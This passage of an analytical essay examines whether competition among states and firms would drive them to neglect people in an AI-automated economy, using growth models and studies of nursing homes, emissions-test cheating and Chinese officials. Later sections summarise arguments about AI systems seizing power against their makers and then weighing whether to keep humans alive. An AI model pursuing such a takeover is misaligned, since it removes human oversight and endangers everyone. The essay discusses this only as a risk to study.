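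In their mathematical model, a government decides how strongly to support a technology. Firms reward it for blocking the technology and consumers reward it for allowing it, but both want their country to be safe. The country may then get into a dispute with another. If one side is clearly stronger, the weaker side backs down. If they are closely matched, neither does, and the outcome depends on their relative strength. Adopting the technology makes a country stronger. Milner and Solstad measure the competitiveness of the international system as

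*competitiveness = p ÷ γ*

where *p* is the chance of a dispute and *γ* is how widely countries differ in strength. When countries are more alike, a small gain in strength is more likely to change who has to give way. Government support for the technology therefore rises as *p* rises or *γ* falls. The firms that oppose the technology also fight it less hard, because they would lose too if their country were defeated.

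To test this, Milner and Solstad compared how concentrated world power was with the spread of 20 important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries over two centuries. Their measure of concentration rises and falls with the sum of the squares of each country's share of world power. That sum is 0.20 for five equal powers, and 0.40 when one power has 60% and four have 10% each.

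Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption. This suggests that rivalry came first, although something else could have driven both rivalry and adoption.

This supports one part of Duvenaud's argument. Workers who want to slow the adoption of AI will probably find it harder to persuade a government that fears its rivals. But the study measured how quickly countries adopted machines, and faster adoption doesn't necessarily mean worse treatment of people. Many of the countries that adopted railways and telephones also built schools and pension systems. Those technologies depended on workers and customers, so the same rivalry could have a different effect when a technology replaces people.

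### Firms that lag and survive

Competition should be strictest among firms, which close much more often than states die. About half of new American businesses close within five years.

Even so, firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reported that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant that outperformed 90% of the industry produced almost twice as much from the same labour, equipment and materials as one that outperformed only 10%. In China and India, it produced more than five times as much.

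A plant half as productive as its rival can survive if customers can't easily switch. Wet concrete hardens before a lorry can take it far, so an unproductive concrete plant with no competitors nearby can keep its customers. In this industry, Syverson found fewer very unproductive plants where many plants were close together. Owners can also stay in business by accepting low profits or working long hours for little money.

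Poor management is another reason for these gaps. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as how they set targets and dealt with poor performance. Firms with better scores were more productive and more likely to survive. Bad management was most common where competition was weak and in family firms that passed control to the eldest son. Selection was therefore removing badly managed firms, but slowly enough that many remained in business.

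Less productive plants close more often. But in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), which covered American makers of simple goods such as sugar, plywood and concrete, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson found that demand for a plant's products mattered more to its survival than its physical efficiency. A firm can therefore survive despite being somewhat wasteful if customers want to buy from it, and some customers might prefer a firm that treats people well.

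Worker cooperatives, which their staff control, are a closer test of whether a firm can put people first. *Anarchist Automation* reports that cooperatives tend to put steady employment and survival ahead of high wages. They keep people in work during recessions but pay somewhat less, and their wages vary more. Competition evidently leaves room for such firms, but the members bear much of the cost by accepting lower pay when business is bad. Members couldn't do this indefinitely if machines did the same work for less than the members needed to live on.

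How a firm tries to look after people strongly affects its ability to compete. If a machine does a job for a fifth of what an employee costs, a firm that keeps the employee in that job has a far bigger handicap than most of the plants Syverson describes. The handicap is much smaller for a firm that installs the machine and pays its former employee a small pension. The evidence on productivity gaps suggests that competition would eliminate the firm that refused to automate long before it eliminated the one that paid pensions.

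### What could make selection stronger

Faster growth would make any handicap matter sooner. Suppose two states start out equal, but one grows a tenth more slowly because it looks after people, while the other spends nothing on them.

| Rival's yearly growth | Generous state's yearly growth | How far behind after 4 years | Time until it is half the rival's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7% | About 1% | About 240 years |
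| 30% | 27% | About 9% | About 30 years |

At today's growth rates, a state growing slightly slower than its rival could take 240 years to fall to half the rival's size. Its leader would barely notice the difference during a term in office, and almost anything else that happened over those 240 years would matter more. If AI made economies grow by 30% a year, a leader would notice the gap quickly, and fear of falling further behind could push the state to pursue faster growth. But a state half the size of its rival can still survive, and its people could be far richer than anyone is today.

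AI could also make success easier to copy. Well-run firms find it hard to spread their methods even to their own branches, because much of what they know is in the heads and habits of their staff. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and colleagues gave a group of Indian textile plants free advice from consultants, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many of the owners had not known about the recommended methods or had not believed they would be profitable.

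An AI manager could give every owner that advice, and a firm could run thousands of copies of its best one. Good firms could then expand without finding and training staff, and weak firms could catch up by renting the same system. As firms became more alike in other ways, spending on people would account for more of the difference in their costs. Pension costs hardly affect which plant survives when one is twice as productive as the other, but they could determine the outcome when the two are nearly identical.

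A decisive military advantage would matter most, because it could bring back conquest. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that states could use AI to dominate their rivals. If one state could disarm another without suffering much harm itself, falling behind would again be dangerous, and governments would have good reason to prioritise military strength over their citizens' comfort.

More powerful weapons don't always make the world more violent, though. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a mathematical model and historical examples to argue that a growing advantage for the attacker can, under certain conditions, leave states better off. In a theory summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026), the effect of deadlier weapons depends on how much people gain by investing in their livelihoods. Deadly weapons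 discourage attacks, but they also make everyone more likely to die young. When returns on investment are high, people have a lot to lose, so deterrence works and peace encourages more investment. When returns are low, people invest less in the future and so have less to lose, and violence increases.

Automation could make ordinary people more likely to turn to violence by lowering what they earn from their skills, but a government with valuable data centres would have a lot to lose in a war.

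### Fewer rivals

Selection weakens when an institution has few rivals. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that firms adopt new technology more slowly in industries where a few companies take most of the revenue. A monopolist could choose to spend some of its profits on people.

The same applies to a state that dominates the world. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that conflict between states will eventually produce such a state. As weapons become more destructive and groups keep fighting for recognition, he expects the world to pass through a series of unstable arrangements until one authority has a monopoly on legitimate violence. Competition between states would then end.

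An end to competition between states would not necessarily make people safer. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* disputes Tilly's view that war abroad leads rulers to demand more from their subjects. It argues that leaders always compete with rivals at home, so they take as much as they can whether or not they face a threat from abroad. On this view, a ruler with no foreign enemies would have one less excuse for neglecting people who could do nothing in return, but would still have reason to spend money on loyal supporters instead.

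In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine reject relying on a dominant power because nobody could do anything if its ruler turned out to be corrupt. They also doubt that great wealth would end rivalry, because tensions between countries have risen recently even though the world is richer than ever. They are more sympathetic to the hope that AI will help people coordinate, but they expect machines to replace workers before that help arrives.

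### Agreements between rivals

Rivals can also agree to compete less. This is easiest for firms in the same country, because a government can impose one rule on all of them. If the law required every hammer maker to pay into a fund for former workers, none would lose customers to a domestic rival by paying. The firms might not be able to arrange this privately, since competition law often forbids rivals to agree on costs or prices. A national law also would not protect them from foreign competitors unless the government taxed imports too.

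No higher government enforces agreements between states, so each state must have its own reason to keep them. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* models two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. Weapons deter attacks and help a state get its way in other disputes. Both states would save money if they armed less, but each needs enough weapons to make an attack on it unprofitable. This "war constraint" limits how far they can reduce their competition. A technology that made surprise attacks easier could therefore leave less room for agreement, even if both governments wanted one.

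The success of arms agreements has also depended heavily on whether each side could check what the other was doing. In 1922, the main naval powers agreed to limit their largest warships, which were hard to hide, and the limits lasted until Japan withdrew in the 1930s. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and they destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, but the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

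Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. It's harder to tell what a data centre is computing, and harder still to tell whether a government is using it to replace officials or soldiers. An agreement to limit computing power would therefore be easier to check than one to keep people in charge.

Agreement is also easier when there are few parties. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology during the Cold War, when they held much of the world's power. If a couple of countries controlled most advanced AI, they might reach a similar agreement. But the nuclear agreement protected the lead that both superpowers already had, and two AI powers could just as easily agree to keep advanced AI from other countries while doing nothing for their own citizens.

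An agreement that protected people from competition would have to limit what states gain by neglecting them. The closest existing example is the global minimum tax. Countries had been cutting their taxes on profits to attract international companies, and in 2021 more than 130 of them agreed to a minimum rate of 15% for the largest ones. A similar minimum tax on AI profits would let a government pay for its citizens' welfare without losing companies to a country that taxed them less. But in June 2025 the United States, home to many of the most profitable companies, persuaded the other G7 countries to exempt American companies from some of the main rules.

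## What looking after people costs a growing institution

A state that grows slightly more slowly than its rival every year will eventually be far smaller, but looking after people need not slow its growth every year. If it spends a fixed amount on them while its economy grows a thousandfold, that spending soon becomes too small a share of the economy to notice. The share doesn't shrink if people's claims grow as fast as the economy, so the pressure Duvenaud describes depends on how fast those claims grow.

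### A simple model

This model is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Two states each produce 100 units a year. One spends nothing on people and reinvests everything, so its output grows by 30% a year, compounding continuously. The other spends an amount *C* on people and reinvests the rest, so its output *Y* grows at the rate

*dY/dt = r × (Y − C)*

where *r* is 30% a year and *C* starts at 20.

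| Spending on people | Size compared with rival after 10 years | After 30 years | In the long run | Yearly spending on people after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 | 81% | 80% | 80% | 20 |
| Grows 10% a year | 74% | 70% | 70% | About 400 |
| Stays at 20% of output | 55% | 17% | Falls towards zero | About 26,800 |

A fixed bill does little damage because the generous state can be treated as two separate economies. One produces 20 units, gives them all to people and never grows. The other starts at 80, reinvests everything and grows as fast as the rival. The state therefore falls towards 80% of its rival's size, but not below it.

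If spending grows by 10% a year, the economy that supports people has to grow too. It must start at 30, so that it can give 20 to people and reinvest 10, which raises its output by 3 units, or 10%. That leaves 70 to keep up with the rival. In general, if spending grows at a rate *g* that is low enough for the state to afford, the state settles at

*final size compared with rival = 1 − (C₀ ÷ Y₀) × r ÷ (r − g)*

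where *C₀* and *Y₀* are spending and output at the start. At a growth rate of 24%, supporting people takes up the whole economy. This is the same as spending a constant fifth of output, because a state that reinvests only four-fifths grows at 24% instead of 30%. If spending grew any faster, it would eventually exceed output.

The initial level of spending also matters a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending in the United States at about 70% of output. A state that began by spending that share on people and never raised the amount would settle at 30% of its rival's size. If it let that spending grow by 10% a year, it would run out of money.

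If the yearly bill for looking after people stays fixed at 20, the temptation to neglect them is strongest at the beginning. Abandoning them would free 20% of output in the first year, about 1.2% after ten years and 0.003% after thirty. A state that kept its promises through the first decade would therefore gain little by breaking them later. If people's claims grew as fast as output, abandoning them would free 20% of output in any year, so the temptation would not fade.

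### Early gaps and slow decisions

A state can lose a war before the size gap between it and its rival levels off. Even with fixed spending, the generous state is 84% of its rival's size after five years, which could be enough to lose a close contest. A firm that falls behind early may also lose customers it can't win back. Whether it survives depends on how strict competition is.

The model also exaggerates the danger, because every real state spends something on its people. If the rival spent 10% of its output on people and the generous state 20%, the generous state would be 41% of the rival's size after 30 years instead of 17%. If both spent the same share, neither would fall behind. The model also assumes that a state gains nothing from this spending, but it might gain public order and have fewer enemies at home.

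Giving people a say can leave a state smaller than giving them an income would. Suppose a state spends nothing on people but asks for their consent before it builds anything, and the delays cut its growth from 30% a year to 29%. After ten years it is 90% of the size of a rival still growing at 30%, and after 30 years 74%. The gap keeps widening, and after about 22 years it is larger than the lasting gap left by the fixed bill of 20. A state under pressure might therefore keep paying people but stop consulting them.

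A participant in the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper expected this pressure to be severe. He argued that once machines can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide will not survive. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that owners could safely let obedient AI systems make the decisions, because what matters is who gets to spend the profits. This would avoid the delay, but people with no profits to spend would have neither a say in decisions nor an income, unless someone chose to support them.

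### Why the bill might grow

Spending on people grows if there are more of them or if each receives more. Population growth alone would make little difference. The world's population grew fastest in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year. If the population grew by 2% a year and the payment to each person stayed the same, the generous state would settle at 79% of its rival's size instead of 80%.

Copies of people could be a much bigger problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin mentions that people might turn themselves into software and make copies to collect more payments. A program might copy itself in minutes, so a state that promised every copy an income could face claims that grew faster than any economy.

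Duvenaud points out that any rule about who receives a basic income also rewards whoever produces the most people who qualify. He fears that a badly designed rule could force everyone to have as many children as possible to keep their share of wealth. He and Wiblin conclude that a lasting basic income would need limits on reproduction or on which new beings qualify.

The cost of looking after people is more likely to rise because each person receives more than because there are more people. Pensioners judge a pension partly by how other people live, so an amount that seemed generous in one decade can seem stingy in the next. In 1980, the British government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with earnings and linked it to prices instead. The pension kept its buying power but fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth by 2008. A later government restored the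 link with earnings.

The British case shows that a democracy can hold payments roughly fixed for decades, and that voters can get that decision reversed. Across the OECD, public social spending has risen from about 15% of output in 1980 to about 21%, partly because populations have aged. Social spending in rich democracies therefore seems closer to keeping pace with output than to staying fixed. If this continued under full automation, the people with the most political power would also be the most expensive to look after, and their states would face the most pressure to cut back.

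### When land and energy run short

People who expect machines to provide for everyone generally assume that a modest life takes a roughly fixed amount of food, housing and medicine, so its cost will become trivial as output grows. Duvenaud replies that land or energy will eventually run short.

Fast growth could bring that day within decades. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew at a rate of 30% a year, as output does in the model, it would match all that sunlight in about 29 years. If the energy came from nuclear fusion, waste heat would make the planet dangerously hot well before then. More efficient machines would delay this, and output could keep growing after energy use stopped growing.

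Once land is scarce, the cost of letting people live on it rises with the economy. If land earns 20% of all income and people occupy half of it, keeping them there costs 10% of output, however large output becomes. This cost is the output that machines could have produced on the same land, and losing it slows the state's growth. After 30 years, a state that gave up 10% of its output in this way would fall to 41% of the size of a rival that gave its machines all the land.

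Duvenaud imagines ten to a hundred people living in luxury on one acre. He thinks others could come to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of simulated beings that seemed more sympathetic or morally superior. In practice, people need far more land. Farms take up about a third of the world's land, or about one and a half acres per person, although machines might grow food on much less.

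*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, gives one reason to think many people could come to share this hostile view of humans. Until now, a culture could survive only if it kept its people alive and productive, which ruled out many ideas that would have harmed them. If machines did the work, a culture that treated people as a waste of land could survive too.

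Ordinary taxes could also force people off their land without any such change in values. Duvenaud compares this to property taxes that push older people out of houses larger than they need. Suppose a family earns $50,000 a year and pays an annual 1% tax on land worth $200,000. If its income grows by 10% a year and the land's value by 25%, then after 25 years it earns about $542,000 a year and owes about $529,000 of that in tax.

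This family is not poor, since its land is now worth about $53 million. In an online comment, Duvenaud describes monkeys that own shares in index funds but still have to sell their forest to a growing city, and then "go broke from rent". The monkeys would go broke only if their investments grew more slowly than rents or if they spent the money too quickly. People who start out renting are in greater danger because they have no land to sell.

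Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if people make up a tiny share of demand, firms may stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because serving machines pays better. A factory that makes insulin for a billion customers can spread its costs over all of them. If most of those customers could no longer pay, the rest might face much higher prices or be unable to buy insulin at all. Machines that could make small batches cheaply would reduce this risk.

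The scarcity that makes people expensive to support would also slow the rate at which a generous state falls behind. If a shortage of land cut both states' growth from 30% a year to 3%, the generous state would take ten times as long to fall as far behind. But when neither state can expand freely, taking land from people or from a neighbour becomes a more attractive way to grow.

### Reserving part of the Earth

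Wiblin doubts that machines would ever need to take people's last land. He expects some agreement to reserve part of the Earth for people while the machine economy expands into space. Even half the Earth's surface would be almost nothing compared with the resources of the solar system.

The amount of sunlight people need shows how small the sacrifice could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates it in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to light the Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky argues that they still wouldn't do it, just as the billionaire Bernard Arnault would refuse a request for $77 from his $170 billion fortune even though he could easily afford it.

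The comparison shows that a low price doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay it. It applies less to states and firms than to the machines Yudkowsky has in mind, which might not care about people at all. Leaders who are human, or whose AI systems obey humans, probably have some wish to keep people alive. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, similarly argues that monkeys survive because many humans want them to, and that competition among humans does nothing to protect them.

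Wiblin's answer also depends on timing. The resources of space can't relieve pressure on land until machines can reach them cheaply. If growth on Earth runs into limits 20 years before then, people living on valuable land will face that pressure for 20 years without relief from space.

Duvenaud's main objection is the question "who are we making this deal with?" He compares people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government that controls the city and wants the monkeys to survive can protect the forest. But if the city grows plot by plot, someone eventually lives next to the last trees and has a strong reason to clear them for a growing family. That person gains a whole plot, even though leaving it as forest would make little difference to the city.

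He concludes that only strong global coordination can produce a lasting good outcome, but that a badly designed global authority could lock in a bad one. Wiblin replies that the great powers would have to divide the resources of space anyway to avoid fighting over them, and could settle people's share of the Earth at the same time. He suggests that they could build an AI system to enforce the division, and let every party inspect the system to check that it would enforce it.

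Such a system could enforce agreements between states, which now lack enforcement, but only if inspectors could tell what it would do once it was more powerful than any state. Duvenaud agrees that rivals will probably get better at reaching agreements, but he expects people to steadily lose influence over the same period. If the machine economy became able to coordinate only after people had lost most of their influence, the resulting agreement might leave them out.

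### Is protection cheap?

In the exchange about Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Greenblatt first doubted that people would lose control at all if each AI system did what its owner wanted. He argued that these systems would warn their owners of the danger and help them keep their power. Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

In his reply, the main question was how much rivals would have to give up to coordinate and avoid a race to the bottom, in which each does something harmful for fear that the others will do it first. He wrote that people might be fine if rivals had to give up little, but might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if they had to give up a lot.

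Greenblatt estimated that protecting people would be cheap. Feeding everyone alive costs around 1% of the world's output today, he wrote, and that share would fall if AI made the economy much larger. In the model, a state that spent a fixed 1% of its output this way would be 99% of its rival's size. But 1% of the world's output is about 37 cents a day for each person, which would buy enough grain at wholesale prices but wouldn't cover housing or medical care.

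Another participant answered that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take closer to 100% of today's output. He accepted that growth would eventually make even this affordable, but warned that until then, supporting people would still be expensive compared with running machines. The model supports his warning, because a large cost does most of its harm in the early years. Greenblatt said that he had meant only the cost of keeping people physically alive, and that a typical person should not find his view reassuring.

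He later gave a much lower figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes there that AI systems have seized power against their makers' wishes, a different danger from the one Duvenaud describes. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks preserving the Earth's environment would probably also use less than a billionth.

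The figure is so small because Greenblatt compares the loss from the delay with everything the machines could ever use across the cosmos. A state with a rival next door has to compare itself with that rival. At 30% growth a year, stopping for one month would leave it permanently about 2.5% smaller than its rival, and stopping for a year, 26% smaller. If the economy doubled every month, a month's delay would leave it half its rival's size.

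Greenblatt acknowledges that his estimate may not hold if several AI systems are racing to expand and can't coordinate, and if protecting people would take a substantial share of any one system's resources. He also notes that organisations rarely get round to small priorities that need few resources but have little to do with the rest of their work. A government could leave people without food because feeding them was nobody's job, even if it would have cost almost nothing.

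The argument depends partly on whether keeping humans in control is a one-time or a permanent burden on a state or firm. One participant in the discussion imagined two teams of people and machines. Team A tells its AI system to gain as much power as possible, while team B adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. He predicted that A would win and that its people would lose control. Greenblatt replied that B's AI system could pursue power just as hard and let its people decide how to use the gains, so B would have an almost even chance of winning.

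This works only if AI systems reliably do what their owners want. For the case where they don't, Greenblatt supposed that B might spend an extra month making its AI system safe, with a 50% chance of success. In his example, that would cut B's chance of winning with its people still in charge from one-half to one-sixth. He saw this as a one-off setback, and thought the other participant expected something that would continually hold B back. In the model, too, a one-off delay leaves a constant gap, while permanently slower growth makes the gap keep widening.

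Duvenaud is unsure whether cleverer advisers would make agreements easier. He imagines neighbouring governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement, but they might also race to make threats they couldn't take back, or propose a deal so complicated that governments with weaker diplomats would refuse it for fear of losing power later.

An agreement that only requires states to support people should be among the easier ones to sustain. If support costs each state 1% of its output, a state that cheats saves just 1%. An agreement to keep people in charge is harder to sustain, because a state that quietly stopped waiting for human decisions could grow faster every year.

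## What firms and governments do when rivals press them

Firms and governments already face situations in which they could grow faster by treating people worse. Their choices in these situations are the most direct evidence on Duvenaud's claim, as long as competition caused the harm. A firm can also neglect people because they have nowhere else to go, because they can't tell that its product is bad, or because nobody enforces the law. More competition would help in some of these cases.

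### Nursing homes paid by the day

Residents of American nursing homes are already in something like the position Duvenaud expects for most people. They don't work, and government programmes pay for most of their care. A home needs them only because each occupied bed brings in money.

Private equity firms have bought many of these homes since the early 2000s. The firms raise money from investors, buy companies largely with borrowed money, and usually try to sell them at a profit within three to seven years. Their managers typically keep 20% of the profits, so they have more reason to increase profits quickly than an owner who plans to run the business for decades.

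Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied how these purchases affected patients. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit homes in their data, which covered 2000 to 2017. They also had records of 4.2 million patients on short stays covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans.

Gupta and colleagues compared patients in the same nursing homes before and after private equity firms bought them, and found that deaths rose by only about 2%. But the homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase, which would hide some of the harm. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that patients tend to choose a home close to where they live, so two similar patients can end up in homes with different kinds of owner because of their addresses. With this method, they found that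 going to a home owned by private equity raised a patient's chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11%. About one patient in six dies in that period, so this amounts to roughly 18 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

After a purchase, nursing assistants worked about 3% fewer hours per patient. They provide most of the daily care, such as helping patients move and keeping them clean. The homes hired more registered nurses, who do the most medical work, and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths occurred mainly among lower-risk patients.

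Medicare's payment system made such cuts profitable. It paid a home a fixed amount for each day of a patient's stay, roughly $515, however good the care was. Nursing staff accounted for about half of a home's running costs, so an owner who cut their hours saved money at once and lost revenue only if patients went elsewhere. Few did, because families find it hard to judge a home's quality and, according to earlier research, paid little attention to published ratings. Care worsened mainly in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare.

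Debt added to the pressure, as interest payments more than tripled after a purchase. In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought the nursing-home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes then had to pay rent. The chain went bankrupt in 2018.

Gupta and colleagues compared private equity firms with other for-profit owners, so their result shows what can happen when an owner pursues profit harder. They acknowledge that they could not fully account for how the firms chose which nursing homes to buy, and that some patients may have benefited slightly. They did not test whether rivals made the owners behave worse.

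### When patients could go elsewhere

Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, compared private equity purchases of nursing homes in competitive markets with purchases in markets where a few homes had most of the patients. They measured quality by staffing, because research links it closely to patients' health.

| Change in homes owned by private equity | Strong local competition | Weak local competition |
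|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses' share of staffing after purchase | Up 20.4% | Up 8.2% |
| Total spending on staff after purchase | Up $2.08 per patient per day | No increase |
| Registered nurses' share after the government introduced star ratings | Up 3.3 percentage points | Up 1.7 percentage points |

The last row shows how much more homes owned by private equity changed than similar homes with other owners after December 2008, when the government began rating every home from one to five stars, partly on staffing. The ratings gave particular weight to registered nurses, and the private equity homes responded by hiring more of them and employing fewer of the practical nurses who rank just below. This improved their care in some respects, but it also shows how closely they followed what the government measured.

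Even among homes it had bought in the same deal, a profit-seeking owner spent more on patients where they could go elsewhere than where they couldn't. Competition therefore seems to have protected residents, and the harm came from weak competition and poor information. But Gandhi and colleagues did not measure deaths, so they can't show that competition would have prevented the ones that Gupta and colleagues found.

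Homes compete for residents who produce nothing, because the government has chosen to pay for each of them. This is encouraging for people who no longer work, but competition between homes does not make the government keep paying.

### Tests that drivers want to pass

Competition had the opposite effect on garages that test cars for pollution. New York State licenses private garages to do these tests and fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period discussed below. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage may also lose valuable repair work.

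*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Cars passed 93% of the tests. Each additional station within a fifth of a mile raised the chance of passing by a little under a tenth of a percentage point, which means that about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had roughly three times that effect.

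Stations in busy areas might test cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's model, age and mileage. Stations that tested only their owner's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and universities, had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. New stations, which often closed within a year, reacted to rivals much more strongly than established ones.

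Competition raised the pass rate only for cars built before 2001, which also pointed to cheating because these cars were easier to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can wipe the fault codes from a car's computer, but the car must then be driven for a while before the computer has completed all its checks again. The rules allowed the older cars to take the test with two of these checks incomplete, but newer cars with only one.

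Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found another sign of cheating. When a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Cars don't become cleaner the day a rule changes, so inspectors had probably adjusted the results.

### The first rival matters most

Competition can matter more than the small effect in New York suggests. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) explain in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that most New York drivers could already choose between several garages, so adding one more changed little. In Chile, about half of the more than 50 local markets they studied had a single firm. The government there decides how many firms may test cars in each area, and it let more into 13 areas, mainly because the number of cars had grown.

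Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections to compare the same cars and the same firms before and after a rival arrived. The chance that a car passed its whole inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly ten percentage points. The pass rate for the pollution test rose from about 90% to 95%, so firms were failing half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%. The effect was largest where the existing firm had been a monopoly. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, where many firms already competed, they found almost no effect, even though other evidence shows that firms there cheat.

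Some invented figures show how a single rival can be enough to make a firm cheat. Suppose two stations each test 1,000 cars a year at a profit of $20 a car. If one begins to pass dirty cars and attracts 300 of the other's customers, its profit rises from $20,000 to $26,000 and the honest station's falls to $14,000. If the honest station starts cheating too, it wins its customers back. Both stations are again making $20,000, but now each risks losing its licence and the air is dirtier. If there were only one station, it would test all 2,000 cars whether or not it cheated, so it would have no reason to risk its licence.

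Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before the new firm opened. The existing firms knew a rival was coming and seem to have been building a reputation for easy passes, an everyday example of selection by anticipation.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving all of an area's pollution tests to one firm. Firms would still compete for the contract, which sets the price they may charge, but not for individual drivers. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do something similar. More competition for customers would help nursing-home residents, because they are the ones a bad home harms, and they will leave if they notice and can go elsewhere. Competition for drivers instead rewards dishonest pollution tests, which please the driver but harm everyone who breathes the air.

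Chile's vehicle safety tests also fit this explanation. Testing firms passed more cars with faulty brakes and other defects when a rival arrived, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers who learned of a fault had it repaired later or drove more carefully, because they would be at risk themselves if the brakes failed.

Competition gave garages a reason to cheat, and they could do so because the state rarely punished them. New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 checks on garages in 2010 but withdrew only 66 licences and suspended 109. Barahona and colleagues doubt that stricter enforcement would be enough, because regulators find it harder to pick out a dishonest firm when every firm is cheating.

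This suggests a more precise version of Duvenaud's worry. Competition tends to benefit whoever is paying, at the expense of people outside the transaction. In an economy of machine-run firms, people with little to spend would be in the same position as the Chileans breathing the dirtier air. A firm could pollute their water or take over their land without losing any customers.

### Officials promoted for growth

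Governments can create rivalry among their own officials. From the late 1970s, China's leaders gave provinces considerable freedom over economic policy but kept control of who governed them. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that between 1979 and 1995, top provincial leaders whose economies did better were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs.

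Many economists have used this result to explain China's rapid growth. On their account, officials compete for promotion, and those whose province or city grows fastest win. An official who closed a dangerous mine or a polluting factory would then help a rival's career. Officials would be under strong pressure to put growth ahead of people, even without the threat of invasion or bankruptcy.

Later research has cast doubt on how well the tournament works. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), Michael Wiebe collected data on politicians in prefectures, the level of government below provinces, and found no correlation between growth and promotion. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu also found no sign that the party gave higher ranks to officials whose provinces grew quickly. Ties to top leaders,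 education and success in collecting revenue did help. The link with revenue suggests that the party may have rewarded officials for strengthening the state itself.

Officials may still pursue growth because they believe it counts towards promotion, but they can also report growth that didn't happen. In *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China*, Zeng and Zhou (2023) compared mayors just below the age at which promotion becomes unlikely with mayors just above it. Before 2013, when the party gave priority to economic output in judging officials, the prospect of promotion raised a city's reported growth by 3.4 percentage points. But satellite images did not show the increase in night-time light that would be expected if the cities' economies had really grown that much faster.

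If growth has so little effect on promotion, or if officials respond by changing the figures, the tournament puts less pressure on people than the theory implies. These studies also measured careers and output, not whether anyone suffered.

Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang came closer to measuring the conflict between growth and welfare in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020). The central government had begun to consider readings of river quality from monitoring stations when promoting officials. The stations detect only pollution released upstream, so the researchers compared polluting factories just upstream of a station with those just downstream. The upstream factories released about 57% less of one major pollutant but were also about 24% less productive.

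Cleaner water was therefore expensive, which explains why officials had avoided enforcing the rules. Adding water quality to the contest made them accept the cost, but only where the station would measure the results. People downstream of the station got much less protection, although the law was the same for everyone.

### Limits on accidental deaths

According to *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an American Economic Association interview with the economist Raymond Fisman, China's government set "death ceilings" in 2004 in response to severe accidents that had killed many workers in coal mines, chemical plants and other industries. The ceilings were limits on accidental deaths, and exceeding them would count against officials.

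Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the results in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). Each province had separate ceilings on deaths from different kinds of accident. If officials had counted honestly, a province with a ceiling of 100 would have reported 101 deaths about as often as 99. Reported totals were instead often just below the ceiling and seldom just above it. This suggests that officials changed the figures when the true number would have damaged their careers.

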